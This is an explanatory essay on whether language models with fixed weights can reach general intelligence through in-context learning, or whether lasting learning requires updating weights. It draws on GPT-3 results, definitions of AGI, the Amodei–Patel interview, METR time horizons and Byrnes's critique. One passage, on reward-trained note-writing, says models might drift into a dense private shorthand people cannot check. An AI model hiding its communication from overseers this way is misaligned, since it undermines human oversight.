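# In-context learning as a route to general AI, and the limits of fine-tuning and context windows

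## What it means for a language model to learn something new

In-context learning is a language model getting better at a task because of material in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and continues it. How it continues depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Training consists of gradient updates, which are small changes to the weights, each computed to reduce the model's error on given examples, repeated over an enormous quantity of text. Someone can therefore give a finished model new information either by putting it in the prompt or by training the model further, which changes the weights.

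Part of the dispute over whether the prompt alone could support general intelligence is about the word "learn". *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, defines learning as updating weights, which would exclude in-context learning. Yet the same article credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with showing in 2020 that models can learn through text. People often switch between these two meanings, usually without harm, but doing so confuses this question. It therefore helps to see what changes inside a model when it processes a prompt, and what doesn't.

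### From tokens to text and back

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Text enters the model as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word; a common word is usually one token, a rare one several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) and passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and then a small feed-forward network works on each list separately. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next.

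Attention matters most here because it lets one part of a prompt affect another. From each token's list of numbers, the layer computes three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds in. When the layer processes token *i*, the weight on token *j*'s value is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in the key, and the weights sum to one. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Taxi fares above 40 euros need a receipt" and ends with a question about a 55-euro taxi ride. Roughly, the question's queries match the rule's keys, so the rule's content helps determine the answer.

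The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. The model's output becomes part of its input, so it can write out an intermediate step and use it later. Because no token attends to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. At GPT-3's dimensions, each token adds about 2.4 million numbers to the cache.

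This loop never changes the weights, however much text the model reads. Whatever a model has picked up from its prompt exists only as the text and the intermediate results that the network has computed from it. The context window limits how much text, measured in tokens, a model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, around 1,500 words. By early 2026, several companies were advertising windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer.

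### Where a new rule can sit

An assistant might answer employees' questions about expenses at one company. The company requires receipts for taxi fares above 40 euros and records client dinners as entertainment, not travel.

Before anyone tells the assistant this, its weights already hold a good deal about expense policies, because its training text included many of them. If asked about the taxi, it will give a sensible answer that would be true at many companies. It might even say 40 euros, but it would be guessing.

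The simplest remedy is to paste the policy into the context window. The assistant then answers from the text, with no gradient update. If the policy is badly written, a handful of past claims with the correct decisions may work better than the rules. This is few-shot prompting, which is in-context learning from worked examples in the prompt. An employee can also correct the assistant during a conversation, and it will usually follow the correction for the rest of it. None of this carries over to the next conversation. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer points out.

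So companies keep information outside the model, in notes or a database. The policy sits in a file, and when a question about taxis comes in, a search program finds the passage about taxis and pastes it into the prompt (this is usually called retrieval-augmented generation). The "memory" of commercial chatbots works this way, and Transformer compares it to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. A note has no effect until it is in the context window, so if the search misses the paragraph on client dinners, the assistant has to guess again. Information can also be lost within one long session. When the text outgrows the window, the software replaces it with a shorter summary so that work can continue (this is called compaction), and the summary may well omit the line about dinners.

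The company can also change the weights. In fine-tuning, engineers train the finished model further on new data, here perhaps a few thousand questions about expenses with correct answers. They could also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model fills in claims by itself and gets a reward whenever the accounts department's checker accepts one. If this works, the assistant applies the 40-euro rule without the policy in its prompt. But training on something new tends to damage what the network could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common precaution is LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones frozen. When the company raises the limit to 50 euros, it has to train the model again and check that the old figure is gone, instead of editing one line in a file.

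Consolidation transfers what a model learned in context into its weights. For example, the assistant could be trained overnight on the corrections it received that day. Test-time training updates the weights while the model is in use, based on the current input or task. Continual learning means learning over a long series of experiences, keeping earlier gains and building on them. This is presumably what the company would like best, because a decent new employee learns this way and after a year knows the policy, the exceptions, and which manager is most lenient. The new employee also explores, which means she chooses some actions for the information they bring and not only for their immediate reward. If she is unsure whether the system accepts a photographed receipt, she submits a small claim to find out. We can't tell from the description of a forward pass whether a model will explore.

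### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3. In 2020 the normal way to get a language model to do a task was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that each task requires a new dataset, that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental regularities in it, and that people seem to need only a brief instruction or a couple of demonstrations. So they trained a model with 175 billion weights, about ten times more than any comparable model before it, and tested it without any gradient updates. The prompt held only an instruction in the zero-shot setting, an instruction and one worked example in the one-shot setting, and as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, in the few-shot setting.

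On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The researchers also invented a task in which they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and the model had to restore the word. On that task it got 8.3%, 45.4% and 67.2% right. The answers to the trivia questions must already have been in the weights, so examples could do little more than show what an answer should look like. On the scrambled words, most of the few-shot accuracy seems to come from the examples. But when the task was to restore a word spelled backwards, accuracy stayed below 1% even with a hundred examples in the prompt.

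Fine-tuned models still scored higher on many tests. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 reached 29.9% few-shot, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights had scored 36.6%. But GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had scored 4% with the same prompting approach only a year earlier, and within the GPT-3 family the gain from examples often grew with model size. That trend made people take prompting seriously as a way to teach models.

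Brown and colleagues placed their work within older research on meta-learning, which means training a model on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Meta-learning has an outer loop, the slow training that sets the weights, and an inner loop, the quick adaptation to a new task. Earlier methods differ in what the inner loop does. In MAML (2017), it takes gradient steps on the new task's examples. In RL² (2016), the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts through changes in its activity from one time step to the next. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 most closely resembled RL², with ordinary text prediction as the outer loop. Unlike with earlier methods, nobody had to design the collection of tasks, because a large enough body of text already contains them in the lists, translations, quizzes and corrected drafts that people write.

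"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from scratch in the prompt or recognises ones it met in training. It suggests that the answer varies by task. Unscrambling words may be closer to learning from scratch, while translation clearly depends on training. The paper uses "meta-learning" to cover both possibilities.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

People who disagree about how far in-context learning can go often turn out to mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

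One meaning of AGI is a system that can do most jobs well. OpenAI's charter defines it this way, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and finds less emphasis on AGI in the principles the company published this year. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities. A model would count as AGI if developers trained it on every occupation in advance and the prompt had to supply only local details such as the 40-euro rule.

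The other meaning is acquiring new skills efficiently, and its best-known statement is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet observes that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess and she had to learn it with a general-purpose mind. We can't infer this about a chess program, because with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge its makers can give it as much skill as they like, and that skill reflects their effort and the data. So Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, with more credit for tasks that demand more generalisation. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and he thinks we can sensibly measure it only over the human range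 of tasks.

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill programs" it produces, which are frozen snapshots of ability at a task. His own example of an intelligent system is a procedure that builds and trains neural networks to play games, and each trained network is only a skill program. By analogy, a deployed language model with fixed weights would be a product of intelligence but not intelligent itself. However, Chollet lets a learning system have a state that changes with feedback, and he doesn't say what the state must be made of. If the contents of the context window can count as that state, the frozen model and its context together are a learning system, and how efficiently it learns is an empirical question. I think much of the argument about in-context learning is about whether to treat the model alone or the model with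 its context as the system being judged.

Both meanings have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival definitions, argues that performance-based ones risk being so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. It also argues that Chollet's approach, which he turned into ARC, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, risks measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

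*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It explicitly excludes economic value from the definition, but its tests include learning. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a standard psychological model of human cognition, and gives each 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

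The tests are modest. One presents a 3,000-word story and asks about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Another, close to the expenses case, teaches the system a procedure for cleaning up a type of dataset and checks a week later whether it can carry the procedure out. The rules make these tests hard for a model with frozen weights. Recall has to happen in a new session with external tools off, so the model starts with an empty context and no notes, and can hardly score anything. The zeros are therefore stronger evidence about the model's design than about GPT-5 in particular, and a more capable model of the same design, tested the same way, would presumably get zero too.

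Someone who believes in context and notes could object that this test is like examining an accountant without the company handbook. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection. They call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a missing ability, and argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be something like a LoRA module that keeps adjusting to new experience. Evidence can settle whether long contexts fail on such tasks, but it is harder to settle whether a notebook counts as part of the mind that uses it, which affects the score.

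Researchers also disagree about how much the zero for memory storage should count. Equal weighting deducts only ten points for it, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can count as generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

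The question is whether a system whose weights stay fixed after training, and which takes in everything new as text, could be generally intelligent in either sense. The answer depends largely on whether a prompt can teach a skill or concept that training never supplied, or can only call up what the model already learned. It also matters how much a context window and a set of notes can retain over months of work, and whether changing the weights instead can add knowledge without destroying what the model had already learned. A system may still fall short if it learns only from what others give it and doesn't seek out information itself.

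## The case that learning in context is enough

People who think in-context learning could be enough for general intelligence usually have a division of labour in mind. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and the same weights then serve every customer. Whatever is particular to one company or one afternoon goes into the context. As an argument, the view runs like this:

1. Training is a one-time cost, which the developer spreads over every user and every copy of the model.
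2. Training on a broad enough range of text and tasks produces a general ability to learn within a session, on top of a stock of facts and skills.
3. Sessions keep getting longer, because context windows grow and models get better at carrying notes from one window to the next.
4. So a model can learn what a job requires while its weights stay as they are.

This view doesn't require training to be efficient. A model reads trillions of words, far more than a person does, but if that happens once and the resulting model then learns quickly, the inefficiency is mainly an expense for the developer. Leaving the weights alone also keeps the price down, because a server can process many customers' requests together through one set of weights, and separate weights for each customer would lose some of that saving. Customers with their own weights would also have to repeat the training whenever a better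 model came out, whereas a text file can be reused with the new model as it is.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that most of what someone learns on a job can be put into text, or that a model working from text can make up for the rest. People rarely state this assumption, but much of the disagreement is about it and about how general the ability in the second premise is.

### Gwern's reading of GPT-3, and an early dissent

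Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or recognises tasks from its training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued firmly that it learns them. He thought that GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks, while GPT-3 had learned to pick up new ones from directions and a few examples. He described GPT-3's attention mechanism as a set of "fast weights", temporary settings that the network computes from the prompt and that do for one session what trained weights do permanently.

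Gwern explains why training a network to predict text could produce learning in context. He argues that a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions, and training selects among them. Solutions that memorise pieces of the data are easy to find, so training favours them when the data is small or narrow. A network trained on only a few sums needs less capacity to store the answers than to represent addition. But text from the whole internet contains too many sums to store, so a solution that actually adds eventually predicts better. Gwern applies the same reasoning to tasks in general, arguing that internet text contains so many slightly different ones that learning each separately would also take too much capacity. It takes less to learn a generic procedure for working out, from the first part of a document, what the rest requires. He supposed that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion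 weights, had been too small for this to happen.

He had some evidence from other systems. Agents trained on a few hundred levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. OpenAI trained a robot hand, Dactyl, in millions of randomly varied simulations. When the hand ran, its network probed its surroundings and stored what it found in its internal state. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose team came across the same effect in reinforcement learning, said "You can't stop it." He thought that any system with a memory would come to learn this way if rewards shaped its use of that memory over a series of related tasks.

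These cases make it plausible that broad training produces models that can learn. They are weaker evidence of how far that learning extends, since an unseen level of a familiar game is still quite similar to the levels used in training. Gwern also admitted that he could not say which abilities further improvement in text prediction would bring, and that he knew of nobody who could.

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), Nostalgebraist, a blogger who had used GPT-2 heavily, was unimpressed by the same results. Nostalgebraist wanted to see the model improve over the course of a prompt, but found only two graphs that plotted its scores against the number of examples. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, the first example helped and the rest added little.

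The arithmetic results bothered him more. The researchers had put 50 solved sums before each question. If GPT-3 had already learned to add from its training text, it should hardly have needed so many to recognize that the task was addition. If it was instead inferring the rules of addition from the examples, that would be a remarkable general reasoning ability, and he saw little reason to expect one in a language model. He suggested a better test: invent false arithmetics with their own rules and see whether the model learned those from examples too. He was most struck that GPT-3 had apparently used made-up words correctly in a sentence on all six attempts, a result to which the paper gave little space.

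Readers objected that the examples raised arithmetic scores greatly, which is hard to explain if they only tell the model which task it is doing. They also pointed out that some abilities had appeared abruptly at the largest size, so a flat curve for smaller models was a poor guide to the future. The first objection has some force, though examples could also produce a large gain by helping the model apply a skill it already has. That explanation would work much less well if the model learned false rules from the examples.

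The blogger also objected, on practical grounds, that prompting has no built-in way to improve with use. Companies will often accept a mediocre system at launch if it gets better as data comes in, and fine-tuning lets them feed that data back into the model. A prompted GPT-3 could use only as much of the data as fit in its short context window. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 3.65 million tokens of his posts to make a chatbot that imitated his writing. Those posts would not fit in even the longest windows that companies advertised at the start of 2026.

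Two years after GPT-3, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "disappointing" had been the consensus in 2020, and marvelled at how things had changed. Nostalgebraist later commented that the post had held up well. The two judgements are compatible. Models became far more useful with prompts than most people had expected, but that usefulness alone doesn't show whether a model learns something new from the examples or only uses them to find what it learned in training.

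### Amodei on learning a job from the context window

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the case in terms of actual jobs. He has a commercial interest in being right, but his version is more hedged than the one his critics tend to attack. In August 2025, according to Transformer, he said only that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. In February 2026 he explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

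Patel began by asking why companies now pay for reinforcement learning environments that teach models to use Slack or a spreadsheet, if models can really learn on the fly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had already raised this objection against people who expect human-like AI soon. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to cover every skill, and compared these environments with earlier training on text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which trained on a broad scrape of the web. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounted to fitting a line through data it had never seen, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks.

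That answer addresses what the environments are for, but it doesn't show that training on many office tasks produces an agent that can learn an unfamiliar one. Amodei said he expects this generalisation to increase.

He also granted that it is puzzling how much data models need, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter. Evolution has already shaped a person's brain, while a language model starts from random weights. So Amodei places training somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. The analogy makes it less surprising that models need so much data, but it also leaves them with no exact counterpart to an adult's long-term learning. Amodei more or less acknowledged this when he said that some human ways of learning have no analogue in models.

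Patel then described how his video editors learn, over many months, what he and his audience like, and become much more valuable than they were in their first week. He said language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he could not help them improve as he would a new employee. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could look through the old interviews and the edit history, read what viewers had written, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought the obstacle was partly that models did not yet operate a computer reliably enough.

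Amodei's best example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, the source files of a software product, while a coding agent reads the relevant files into its context and starts work. Amodei said that lacking a year's experience at the company is not high on the list of people's complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase works as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei thought this conceded his point, because if reading the codebase is enough, everything the engineer had to learn on the job was available through the context window.

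Amodei is right about that case, but Patel's objection still stands, because programmers write down an unusual share of what they know, in a form that a machine can read and often test. In the expenses example, the 40-euro rule is written down in this way, but knowledge of which manager is lenient is not. A model may be able to recover part of an editor's sense of what Patel will find funny from the history of edits, but how much is an open question.

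The two also disagreed about whether coding agents help as much as people think. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they already knew, felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. His figure is an impression from inside one company, and the study tested tools well out of date. Still, developers who know their own code are hard to match for an agent that has just opened it, and an AI that learns on the job would eventually have to compete with them.

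He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and noted that a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. His central claim was that broad knowledge from training, combined with adaptation in context, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, a very large number of AI systems with the abilities of top scientists. He added that he didn't know for sure and that there might be gaps. He was much more confident that existing methods would bring in trillions of dollars, which could happen even if they never produced general intelligence.

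Context length matters a lot to this argument, and Amodei called it an engineering problem rather than a research problem. The developer has to train the model on longer texts and then fit each user's KV cache in the chips' memory. Patel answered that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then seemed to stay in roughly the same range. He added that people notice models getting worse as the text gets much longer. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model at one length and serves it at a longer one. He acknowledged that training at long lengths may be harder, and said he could no longer follow the memory problem in detail. His confidence therefore rests partly on colleagues' work that he didn't describe.

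Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, had gone further and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. This work is partly a hedge against context falling short, but the one approach to continual learning that Amodei named was to make the context longer. In his view, a single model that learns on the job may turn out to be a model with a very long context, and he doesn't seem to mind either way. Asked when an AI would match an editor with six months' experience, he guessed one to three years and called that a hunch at about even odds.

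### Systems that learn around a fixed model

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, cares even less about the distinction. Patel had argued in June 2025 that models are stuck with the abilities they have out of the box, because no amount of adjusting their instructions produces anything like the improvement an employee makes. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Lambert replied that Patel was asking the technology to resemble people. He argued that engineers who have built an aeroplane should work on turning it into an airliner and stop trying to build a bird. He is certain that language model systems will learn continually, though never in the way humans do.

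Lambert used "systems" to mean a model together with its memory, its search tools and a lot of computation, and he judged the whole by its behaviour. If an assistant acts tomorrow on a correction it was given today, he doesn't care whether the correction is stored in the weights or in a file. He thought Patel had been disappointed because these systems were still at an early stage, since human work takes an immense amount of context and companies were only beginning to supply it. He also repeated a question Chollet had asked Patel: what is the difference between adapting to a new task and learning on the fly?

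One difference is whether learning accumulates. A system can adapt well to each of a hundred tasks and be no better at the hundredth than at the first. Lambert would answer that memory features take care of this, and he predicted that they would start to seem magical with the stronger models of the following 18 months. That period ends around the beginning of 2027. He also considered existing models to be AGI already, so his claim that continual learning is no bottleneck is about future progress and sets a lower bar for general intelligence than Chollet's definition does.

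A more detailed plan for accumulation is called prosaic continual learning, "prosaic" because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. A model does a task with everything relevant in its context. Before it stops, it writes two kinds of text. Short memories, such as "this client wants reports in German", go into the context of every later session. Longer documentation of what it did and found stays on disk for later sessions to look up. People who use coding agents already work this way, with a short file of standing instructions that points to longer files.

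Having models write notes for later sessions works only moderately well so far, and a likely reason is that good notes are hard to write. The model has to distinguish what it picked up during the session from what is in its weights and so available to any fresh copy. It also has to predict how a copy that lacks the session will understand the note. Models also make mistakes when reading notes, such as bringing up an irrelevant memory in every conversation.

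Reinforcement learning could train both skills together. Instead of rewarding a model for the task it has just finished, the developer would give its notes to fresh copies, set them further tasks, and compute a reward such as

reward = average score of the later copies − λ × length of the notes,

where λ sets the price of each extra token. Most of the later tasks would resemble the original one, so that useful lessons pay off. Some would be unrelated, so that the copies also learn when to ignore a note. The scheme started as an untested sketch, and its obvious weakness is that the notes only have to work for copies of the model. Training might therefore push them towards a dense private shorthand that people can't check.

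Supporters of the plan separate information from intelligence. Notes give the model information specific to a company but don't make it more intelligent. Gains in general ability come from the developer's next model, which is given the same notes and may be able to shorten them. Supporters point out that adults keep acquiring knowledge without getting better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But a good deal of expertise doesn't fit clearly into either category. A radiologist with ten years of training has learned more than facts about scans, and it isn't clear that she could write down the rest for someone else to use.

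### Time horizons

This view rests mainly on the observation that models with fixed weights can finish longer and longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It finds that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later measured horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

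A person who spends 12 hours on a programming task usually spends much of that time learning things, such as how the existing code behaves or why the first attempt failed. A model that completes the same task has to keep what it learns in its context. Progress continued as tasks grew from minutes to hours, whereas we might have expected it to stall if the inability to update weights were a severe handicap.

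But the measure requires success only half the time, far less than an employer would want. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also self-contained, and the people METR times are new to them, so the comparison is with a skilled newcomer. Six months of full-time work is roughly a thousand hours, about six doublings beyond 16 hours. Even if the trend continued that far, it would produce a model that could finish a very long assignment, which is different from one that gets better at short assignments over six months, as Patel's editors do.

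Each new point on the trend also comes from a newly trained model, so the rise mixes better use of context with better weights, and METR's figures can't separate the two. That leaves room for the sceptical view of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that context of any size can only help a model choose among ideas already within its reach. That reach is greatest in programming. A task may take a person 12 hours partly because she hasn't read the enormous amount of public code that the model has. The model may finish the same task by recombining solutions it has met before, and what looks like learning during the task may mostly be working out which of them applies.

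This reply doesn't make the achievement less useful, and someone who defines general intelligence by economic value could readily accept it. But it weakens the argument that completing long tasks shows an ability to learn. Nostalgebraist's false arithmetic would be a better test if scaled up to a day's work, such as a long programming task in a language whose rules are in the prompt but not in the training data.

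## The case that lasting learning must change the weights

Critics give different reasons for thinking a model must change its weights to keep learning. Dwarkesh Patel has tried to teach models parts of his own work and found that nothing he taught them lasted. Steven Byrnes argues that the transformer's design prevents a frozen network from building up new concepts, however much it reads or writes. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think the world is too large for any finished model to capture. People often conflate these arguments, but evidence against one may not weaken the others. The critics also differ on the remedy. Patel wants developers to update existing models, Byrnes expects somebody to invent a new learning algorithm, and Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build one.

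### Patel's tools and his editors

Patel wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that by June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models. The tools tidied automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and helped him draft essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. His editors had got better by noticing small things for themselves, and he knew of no way to get a model to improve like that.

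He did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, and he replaced them with his own. About four paragraphs in, its suggestions became good. When the session ended, the model lost its sense of his style. Compaction caused a similar loss. Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

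Patel compared this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student starts to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy fits a physical skill better than it fits his own examples. If four rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach the model his style, he could save them and paste them into the next session. A programmer can write the reason for an optimisation in a comment beside the code, where the model will see it before changing anything. These fixes don't capture what his editors learned over months without anyone writing it down, which is the part he values most.

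In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature. He also thought RL could be more like learning on the job than Patel allowed, since people mostly learn by noticing from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree that were shrinking.

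If he is right, the disagreement is largely about timing. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

### Skills without a simulator

A year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why models had got better at programming so much faster than at operating a computer. A program can check the result of both kinds of task, including whether an online order delivered the right item. He thinks models improved faster at programming largely because they can practise the same task repeatedly. To train a model on programming, a developer makes a thousand identical copies of a software project, has an agent in each try to add the same missing feature,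 and rewards the ones that succeed. A developer can't have a thousand agents make the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers get round this by building imitations of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expects coding models to take over that labour, so he doesn't think computer use will stay hard to train for much longer. He worries about work that nobody can simulate. A business, a lawsuit or an election campaign takes months or years to produce a result, and happens only once. No developer can rerun the 1948 Senate race in Texas a thousand times to find out which of Lyndon Johnson's decisions won it.

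AI companies are betting that practice on enough simulated tasks will produce an agent that can handle these situations anyway. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He cites Amodei's remark that a model may do worse when a company trains it on short contexts and serves it with long ones as evidence against the bet. He asks why skill would carry over from office exercises to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a model can mishandle long text for reasons that have little to do with whether its skills transfer.

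His reply to the companies doesn't depend on that remark. Patel had argued in December 2025 that no fixed set of skills covers even one job, because the work changes from day to day. An agent that meets a situation its training didn't cover has to learn from it, and the question is where the agent stores what it learns.

### The growing cache

If everything stays in the context, the KV cache grows with every token. Patel works this out for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would need roughly 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much memory as the weights themselves. Training stores far less per token. The model read 15 trillion tokens and ended up with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

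70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The ratio between the two is about 35 million. This greatly overstates how much more information the prompt provides, because the software computes the cache from the text, and a token takes fewer than 20 bits to write down. But the model needs the full cache in memory while it runs, so a company that wanted to keep years of experience in context for millions of users would need that memory for each user.

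Patel also thinks compression makes for better learning. People keep a few lessons and some intuitions from their working lives, not a transcript, and he notes that some people with near-perfect recall of meaningless lists have trouble with metaphor and abstraction. The argument resembles Gwern's account of why large models generalise. A cache that keeps every token puts no pressure on the model to find a rule behind them.

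But Gwern's account also creates a difficulty for Patel. The pressure to generalise comes from having far more data than the network can store. One person's work over six months might come to only a few million tokens, which a network with 70 billion weights could memorise. Moving experience into the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model extracts the lesson from it, so some part of the training procedure has to separate the lesson from the transcript.

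A related problem, acknowledged in the later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is that gradient updates need a great deal of data. Tab, the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor, does learn from use, but it learns only which edits people accept, and it does so from over 400 million requests a day. One user's session may give a person plenty to learn from but contain far too little data to train a model, although models can learn in context from much less data than training requires.

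Patel wants to combine in-context learning with training. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an assistant might work beside someone for a week in a single context. If the user approves of the result, training would transfer what the assistant had learned into the weights, so other users would benefit too. This is closer to Amodei's position than their interview suggests, because it relies on the model first learning the right things in context. The plan would fail if models can't do that, and Byrnes thinks they can't for the most important kind of learning.

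### Information and knowledge

In March 2026, Byrnes complained that people discuss continual learning as though the problem were losing track of information, when the harder problem is building knowledge. He uses "information" to mean something a person can use with the concepts she already has, such as the 40-euro limit on taxi fares. Knowledge includes the concepts themselves and the connections between them that give a fact meaning.

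He illustrates this with a man from 30,000 BC, whom he calls Grog. Someone gives Grog a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks and asks him to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog looks up a laser safety rule and finds terms he doesn't understand, such as pulse duration, beam diameter and diffuse reflection. When he looks those up, the explanations contain more terms he doesn't understand. An engineer finds the same safety manual useful because she has spent years learning optics. Grog would also need to spend years learning it, which would change his brain.

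Language models rarely look like Grog, because their training text covers nearly everything people have written. Byrnes therefore asks what would happen if many of them worked in a sealed data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years. Human scientists in that position would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks that language models with fixed weights would not, even with unlimited context, because they could not build on any concept missing from their training.

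### An imitator that watches another network learn

Part of his case concerns imitation. A deep Q-network is a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen and the score. For each possible move it estimates Q, the total number of points it can expect from there on, with later points counting slightly less. After each move it measures how wrong the estimate was:

error = r + γ · max Q(next screen, next move) − Q(screen, move)

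Here *r* is the number of points the program has just won and γ is a discount a little below one. The program then adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network starts with random moves and improves over about a million updates.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained on this whole process to predict each next move, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. If the original network kept training, it could discover strategies it had never used before. Byrnes says the frozen transformer would not do so over the next ten million moves, even if its context window held all of them.

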